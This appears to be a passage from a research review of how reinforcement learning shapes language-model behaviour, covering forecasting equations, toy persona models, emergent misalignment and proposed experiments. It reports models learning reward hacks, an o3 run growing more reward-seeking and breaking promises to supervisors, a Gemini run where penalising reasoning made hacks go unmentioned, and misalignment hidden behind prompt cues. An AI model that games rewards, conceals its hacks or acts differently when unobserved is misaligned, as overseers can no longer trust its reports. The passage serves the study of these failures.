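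Over 318 post-training runs, the equation's predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling. The equation therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for about 21%. This is a good result for a formula with one fitted constant. However, all the runs come from one company, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted gains are the right size.

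The 318 runs test the reward equation but not the log-odds equation. The reward equation follows if each response's log-weight changes in proportion to its advantage alone, as it would under natural gradient ascent. It lacks the factor $\pi$ that makes common behaviours grow faster than equally good rare ones. The correlation is therefore not evidence that one motive's small initial lead over an equally rewarded one will grow.

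A forecast of reward also doesn't predict quality. In an early version of the alignment teacher's training, scores on a separate test of conversation quality peaked and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward model.

### Forecasting misbehaviour

Reflection tests the log-odds equation more directly by forecasting misbehaviours that its graders could detect. With the same constant and only measurements from before RL, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. Reflection plots the forecasts against observations but gives no overall success rate, so this result is harder to assess than the correlation for rewards.

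Because $g$ comes from scored responses, developers can score the same responses with a proposed reward and check whether $g$ changes sign before they start a training run. Reflection used its predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced templated responses and unnecessary formatting. These faults are mild and easy for a grader to see, and it is unknown whether the method would work for deception.

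A forecast based on an initial sample can't cover a behaviour that is missing from that sample. With 40 groups of eight responses, for example, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of responses has only a 27% chance of appearing, and one or two cases are too few to estimate its reward advantage. Such behaviours can matter later. While training Beam's other version, the "agentic teacher", Reflection had to update its grading instructions during the run as the model discovered new reward hacks.

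A study of much smaller models suggests how rare a behaviour can be and still become dominant. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters on games played by an ideal Bayesian player. They then used RL in situations where a familiar rule no longer worked. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of the outcome was the number of groups in which the action was expected to win. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the action. Changing the model size or learning rate moved this threshold, but the number of groups still predicted the outcome.

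Beam's production RL jobs generated more than 80 million responses. A reward hack appearing in one response per million would occur about 80 times, mostly in separate groups. If the threshold were similar at this scale, RL could learn a hack that no practical test of the starting checkpoint would reveal. But nobody has measured the threshold in a large model, and a real hack may work on only a few tasks.

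When the rare behaviour is desirable, developers can train the model to do it more often before RL. Beam rarely declined to answer questions, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples in which two thirds of the responses declined and the rest were correct. RL then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes declining the better choice when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same. This follows the recommendation drawn from the toy model but doesn't test it, because Reflection reports no run without the added examples.

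Starting checkpoints with the same score can also learn at different speeds. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. This did not change the model's initial score for conversation quality, but the score then rose much faster under the same RL recipe. The reward equation could explain this if the rewritten examples increased the spread of rewards. If they did not, something else about the starting checkpoint must matter, as it seemed to in the small models that had seen different amounts of one style of mathematics.

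### Effects on other tasks

The equation describes a behaviour under one reward, but training on one task can change behaviour on another. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training, it also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. A forecast based only on the reward for those conversations would have left out the cause. Reflection reduced the habit by penalising it in ordinary conversations too.

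In the toy model with two characters, Alice and Bob, RL on one kind of question reduced accuracy on the other kind to zero. This did not happen in Beam. For about a quarter of its main RL run, the agentic teacher trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its scores on software engineering held steady. It then trained only on software engineering, and its scores on the other subjects did not fall. Its score on a web-browsing test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any browsing tasks.

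This result doesn't contradict the toy model, because Beam presumably did not start with characters like Alice and Bob. But it suggests that narrow RL doesn't typically cause the large loss of ability seen in the toy model.

After merging the two teachers, Reflection looked for a related problem it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model reasons well only on prompts that resemble the agentic teacher's training and behaves well only on prompts that resemble the alignment teacher's. On tasks that placed hard problems inside ordinary conversations, the merged model's reasoning did not get significantly worse. But some dependence on the type of prompt remained, as models sometimes ignored small changes such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behaviour.

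### How much does the start settle?

For some safety tests, SFT seems to matter more than the RL that follows. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model had very similar results on moral dilemmas, harmful requests and a coding task that they could cheat on. The researchers had not expected this and caution that it may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini. Reflection cites a similar finding for Olmo 3.

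The comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because it doesn't include the models before SFT. One reader also objected that Gemini's safety RL may be weak. The log-odds equation allows for this, since a behaviour that hardly affects the reward should stay at its starting rate. Testing this explanation would require knowing the reward advantage of each behaviour during Gemini's RL.

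In Beam, the starting checkpoint predicted which alignment-related behaviours would appear, but their frequency could change greatly during RL. Reflection compares this with Wong, Engels and Nanda's earlier work on reward hacking. The two findings are compatible if Gemini's RL put little pressure on the behaviours tested in it, while Beam's RL put more pressure on some of the behaviours tested there.

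Even when SFT determines a behaviour, developers may struggle to correct it during SFT. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting training examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait. The traits it examines in Gemini include negative emotion and confusion about the date. Subliminal learning could produce this result, but the researchers consider seven possible explanations.

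### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A model's motives can also change during RL. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. They examined whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or what it believed its grader would reward. These two motives usually lead to the same behaviour in training, as do the aligned and misaligned characters in Geodesic's toy model.

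To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
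|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any text about honesty made the model more honest, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

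A broader test used harmless preferences about coding style, such as double or single quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference as RL continued, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed little over RL, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular and not just to whatever the documents said. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

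These results show that the motives behind good behaviour can change a lot within one RL run. They don't test the log-odds equation, because Højmark and colleagues did not measure how common reward-seeking was at the start or how much extra reward it earned. They also did not repeat the run from a different starting checkpoint, so the comparison can't show whether a better start would have prevented the change.

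*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as RL tasks become more diverse. In a simple version of the argument, based on the update rule for log-weights, a trick that works in one environment gains weight only there, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can gain weight in all of them. If reward-seeking starts out a tenth as frequent as the trick, about ten times as many environments could make up for the difference. The o3 comparison doesn't test this prediction because it follows one run over time and doesn't vary task diversity.

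### A penalty on written reasoning

Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* assumes that the reward generally ignores what a model writes while reasoning. Google accidentally created an exception when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The measurements in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

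During that run, terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

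A toy model with two ways of gaming a task, one where the model mentions its shortcut and one where it stays silent, would predict the change in openness. Both normally earn the same reward. A penalty for mentioning the shortcut lowers the reward only for the open version, so the silent version becomes more common relative to the open one. In Google's run, the odds that a hack was silent rose about 4.5-fold.

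The 61% figure is easy to misread because it measures terms, not hacks. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of hacks the model openly discussed would have fallen by only about 10%. The model may also have learned to describe the same plans in words that the measurement missed. Either way, a developer relying on those terms would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was probably increasing.

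Reward can also change behaviour that the grader doesn't see. In the two-language version of the Alice and Bob experiment, the reward depended only on the final answer, yet RL also changed the language of the reasoning. The score directly affects the behaviour it measures, and other behaviour can change because the model produces the two together. Hiding the reasoning from the grader therefore removes one direct incentive to conceal, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay honest. Reflection takes this approach with Beam's agentic teacher, monitoring its reasoning for signs of hacking without directly penalising what it writes.

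### Predictions and tests

Researchers have tested two of the predictions in the table only in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far larger than most toy models but much smaller than Beam.

| Toy prediction | Test in a larger model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour's change during RL depends on its starting rate and reward advantage | Forecasts of misbehaviour in Beam's alignment teacher | Predicted whether misbehaviours would spread or decline; no overall success rate |
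| Average reward rises faster when responses to the same prompt earn more varied rewards | 318 Beam runs | Correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling |
| Behaviours that don't affect the reward stay at their starting rate | Gemini with SFT only, compared with the production models | Similar safety results, but the reward advantages are unknown |
| A hidden motive can gain ground during RL if it earns more reward | Early and late o3 checkpoints | Reward-seeking increased; its starting rate and reward advantage are unknown |
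| Penalising open discussion of hacks favours silent ones | Google's accidental penalty | Silent share rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in one small run |
| RL on one kind of task can hide abilities on another | Phases of Beam's RL limited to certain subjects | No loss, but no known character that refused the other tasks |
| Narrow bad training spreads more by task than by topic | Askin and colleagues' English models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Held in all three models |
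| Strong, common patterns form first | Persona vectors in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 | Some traits formed very early and humour later; the strength of each pattern in the text is unknown |
| Between equally rewarded motives, the one that starts ahead gains more | None yet | Unknown |
| A rare action needs about 35 winning groups for even odds of taking over | None yet | Unknown |
| More diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely | None yet | Unknown |

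## What can a toy model not show, and how should one be built to test a theory?

Researchers have tested few of toy models' predictions in large models, so most of the evidence for those predictions still comes from toy models. The strength of that evidence depends on what a researcher is trying to prove with the toy model.

### Three kinds of claim

One working toy model is enough to show that something is possible. A toy model can also show that a mechanism causes an effect inside the toy, if researchers change only that mechanism. To claim that the same mechanism operates in a frontier model, they need evidence from the frontier model, ideally a correct prediction that does not follow from a rival theory.

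Barzdukas and colleagues mainly claim that a model can succeed in training without behaving well elsewhere, and they call their Alice and Bob models "existence proofs" of this. They suggest that natural failures may work in a similar way at some level of abstraction, but they don't claim to have shown it. Geodesic Research proves a mechanism only for its own equations, and describes its toy models as "intuition pumps" for what might happen in language models.

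Askin and colleagues varied the similarity of tasks and of domains separately in their synthetic world, which shows what drives the spread of misaligned answers there, and they found the same pattern in English. They say it is still an open question whether their result about pretraining data holds for natural language, because the pretraining runs needed to test it would cost too much. Reflection's forecasts of Beam's training gains come closest to showing a toy model's mechanism at work in a very large model.

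### Planted structure and arbitrary labels

Barzdukas and colleagues planted both Alice and Bob in the model, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary pretraining produces such characters. It can still show what reinforcement learning (RL) does with them, because the researchers didn't decide in advance which character would win. They removed the artificial features individually but found it difficult to remove them all at once.

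Geodesic Research proposes a more natural test. Researchers would give a model a harmless habit, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, in a chosen share of its responses. They would then run RL on ordinary tasks and measure how common the habit is afterwards. Geodesic's equations predict that a habit found in 70% of successful responses becomes more common and one found in 30% becomes rarer. Reflection's forecasting rule predicts no change in either case, because the habit doesn't affect the reward. Researchers would still be planting the habit, but the test could show which equation describes RL better.

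The answer labelled "misaligned" in Askin and colleagues' synthetic world has no harmful meaning, so the toy model can't show whether cruelty spreads more easily than kindness.

The lack of meaning has advantages, though. Nothing in the synthetic world can spread because of what the words mean, and scoring is exact, since every output matches one answer, the other or neither. Responses in English have to be judged by a person or a model. When Li and colleagues compared their judge model's scores for evil with a person's scores on 200 responses, the correlation was only 0.60. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment for the same outputs.

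### Too few runs and too many explanations

To study the effect of pretraining data, Askin and colleagues trained one network for each of four proportions of misaligned answers. They tested each network on 96 combinations of domain and task. More test prompts measure those four networks more precisely, but they don't show how much the results would change if the networks were retrained from different random seeds. Studies of real models have the same problem. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds.

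Researchers can do extra runs where a result looks odd. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On some questions, adding more insecure code made the model less misaligned, so they increased the number of seeds from three to six for three of the mixtures. The confidence intervals at the peak and the trough of misalignment didn't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

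More runs don't help distinguish between theories that predict the same result. Giordani took the similarity between a pretrained model and one fine-tuned on insecure code as a sign that the fine-tuned model had lost its safety training. Persona selection could also explain the similarity, because it holds that the misaligned character comes from the pretrained model. Evidence against one of these theories doesn't establish the other, since Li and colleagues and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offer further explanations.

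### Missing ingredients

Tice and colleagues never ran RL on the models they trained with documents about well-behaved AI. When OpenAI used the same documents in a pipeline that included RL, the documents' benefit faded on tests that didn't resemble them. But OpenAI also used a different model, added the documents only in midtraining without mixing in other text, left out safety training, and let the model reason before answering. Any of these differences could have contributed to the fading.

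Geodesic, which did the original work, now says in its research agenda that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once production post-training follows. It plans to train a 120-billion-parameter model with RL on agent tasks. A smaller experiment, running RL on Tice and colleagues' released models with nothing else changed, would show how RL alone affects the benefit of alignment pretraining.

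Africa and Irving of Resolution expect the structure learned from current human text to change eventually, because no such text can demonstrate superhuman ability. For example, text about honest experts mostly describes work that other experts can check, so it offers little guidance on how an honest system should behave when no person can check its work.

Africa and Irving's reply relies on path dependence. Developers already use models to write training data for later models, so a good starting point might influence everything that follows. Beyond human level, the training signal would come from scalable oversight, in which models help people supervise other models. Africa and Irving leave open whether the path would stay predictable at that stage. Researchers could test a limited version of this question by pretraining a toy model on honest and dishonest speakers who solve problems of up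 to three steps, using RL to teach it six-step problems, and checking whether the two characters still differ in the same ways. This would test whether the characters persist beyond the ability shown in the pretraining data, though not beyond human ability.

### Behaviour that moves out of sight

Even if researchers find the thousand or so dimensions that Africa and Irving hope for, the two worry that training a model towards a good point among those dimensions would only push the bad behaviour into others, since a model has trillions of weights.

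An invented example with two numbers shows when this could happen. Let $m$ be the part of a bad behaviour that a test measures and $h$ the part that it misses. Suppose the training tasks favour a total of 1, and developers add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the measured part:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m + h - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\, m^2.$$

If both parts start at 0.5, gradient descent takes $m$ to 0 and $h$ to 1. The test then detects no bad behaviour, but the model behaves as badly as before. If the tasks don't favour the bad behaviour, only the penalty affects training, so $m$ still goes to 0 but $h$ stays at 0.5. In this case, training removes only the part of the bad behaviour that the test measures, and none of it moves into $h$.

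Dubiński and colleagues found something like the second case in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. A misaligned model later trained on up to 10,000 harmless chats also behaved well on the standard questions but was misaligned when the prompt resembled the code data.

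The cue can be much less technical. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. The security-course version of the insecure-code experiment also looks less harmless, since GPT-4.1 was misaligned after that training when test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. These fixes often reduced misalignment even when the cues were present, so they can still be useful, but a developer who ran only the standard questions would have missed the misalignment that remained.

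Africa and Irving propose gentle measurement, which means not training against the signals that developers use to monitor a model. They cite a case in which training models to ignore a cue linked to sycophancy made the models' written reasoning less faithful. Training on a coarse statistic worked better than training on the full distribution of responses. In the two-number example, gentle measurement means setting $\lambda$ to zero so that $m$ remains a reliable sign of the total. Developers then have to reduce the behaviour in another way, such as by changing what the tasks reward. Toy models are useful for testing such methods because a researcher can list every combination of task and domain and check each one for leftover behaviour.

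### From a disagreement to an experiment

A toy that avoids these errors starts from a disagreement between theories. One way to build it has five steps.

1. **Write down a result on which two theories disagree.** If both expect the same outcome, the experiment can't decide between them.
2. **Choose the smallest system that contains the disputed ingredient.** A world without consistent speakers, for instance, can't give persona selection a fair test.
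3. **Fix the predictions, test questions and scoring rules before training.** Betley's team found much more misalignment on the questions it picked afterwards than on those it had fixed in advance.
4. **Run controls and several seeds.** The controls should include harmless training of the same length, because any further training can change a model.
5. **Repeat the experiment one step closer to real training.** Adding one ingredient at a time makes it possible to tell which one changed the result.

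### A proposed test of two explanations

The following design is a proposal, with predictions but no results. It compares two explanations of emergent misalignment, persona selection and the loss of earlier safety training. Their predictions differ most clearly for a network that has bad characters to select but has had no safety training.

Askin and colleagues' synthetic world is a good starting point, but every network in it was pretrained on text that included misaligned answers and then went through alignment training. The pretraining text also has no consistent speakers. The proposed design varies both the misaligned answers in pretraining and the alignment training, and it adds consistent speakers.

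Each prompt contains six different steps, and step 1 counts as following step 6. There are six tasks, one for each position. The good answer to a task is the step in its position, the bad answer is the next step, and the neutral answer is the previous step. Each step is the good answer to one task, so a network can learn to name all six without seeing a bad answer. Each pretraining document contains several prompts, all answered by one speaker who always gives the same kind of answer.

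One set of pretraining documents has equal numbers of good and bad speakers. In the other set, neutral speakers replace the bad ones. One copy of each pretrained network gets alignment training on good answers to all tasks, and another copy skips it. Each of the four networks then trains on bad answers to one task in one domain until it gives the bad answer there 90% of the time. The table shows what a pure version of each theory predicts for the other five tasks, on prompts with no earlier answers to reveal what kind of speaker is answering.

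| Speakers in pretraining | Alignment stage | Persona selection | Loss of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | Yes | Bad answers rise from about 0% to 90% | Bad answers rise from about 0% to at most 50% |
| Good and bad | No | Bad answers rise from 50% to 90% | Bad answers stay at 50% |
| Good and neutral | Yes | Good answers stay near 100% | Neutral answers return, up to 50% |
| Good and neutral | No | Half good, half neutral, as before | Half good, half neutral, as before |

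If the narrow training only changes the weights on speakers, a 90% rate of bad answers on the trained task means that bad speakers have 90% of the weight, and they give bad answers to every task. If it only undoes alignment training, the rate of bad answers on other tasks can return to its pretraining level but not exceed it. If pretraining had no bad speakers, a bad answer is equally unlikely from good and neutral speakers, so Bayesian updating shifts no weight between them. The network must still learn the bad answer, but persona selection gives no reason for bad answers to spread to other tasks.

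The second row is the most direct test, because those networks have no safety training to lose. The third row tests the loss of safety training separately, since neutral answers could return without any bad character. Both processes might occur together, so each theory would be partly right if bad answers rose to 90% in the second row and neutral answers returned in the third.

Neither theory predicts bad answers in the last two rows. If they appeared, the network might have learned to find the good answer and move one step along, much as the letter-counting models kept their old ability and added one. The design can also detect a simpler habit, naming the same step for every task. If the bad training used task 3, whose bad answer is step 4, a network that had merely learned to name step 4 would give the good answer to task 4 and the neutral answer to task 5.

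Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first trains the networks for the same number of steps on a new, harmless task. If alignment also weakens there, the bad answers can't be the whole cause. Evidence from real models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, though less than after the most downvoted ones. Domingues and colleagues found almost none after fine-tuning on good answers to the prompts in their harmful datasets. The second control shuffles answers between speakers before pretraining. If bad answers then spread just as far, consistent characters aren't necessary for the effect.

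The number of seeds depends on how much runs vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, detecting a 20-point difference takes nine runs per condition and a 10-point difference takes 36. The 40-point gap in the second row would need only a handful. With Askin and colleagues' settings, one pretraining run uses about 250 million tokens, so ten runs for each set of documents would together use about 1% as much text as one of Tice and colleagues' models.

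The next step towards real training could be to train models on simple English stories, with malicious characters in one version and none in the other. Existing language models correspond only roughly to parts of the table. Tice and colleagues' filtered model became broadly misaligned after narrow training, but the filter removed discussion of AI and left human villains in the text, so there were still malicious characters to select.

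More evidence comes from models without safety training. Zhang and colleagues cite signs of emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, good behaviour spread in a model trained only to be helpful. Selecting a better character can explain that spread, but losing earlier safety training can't.
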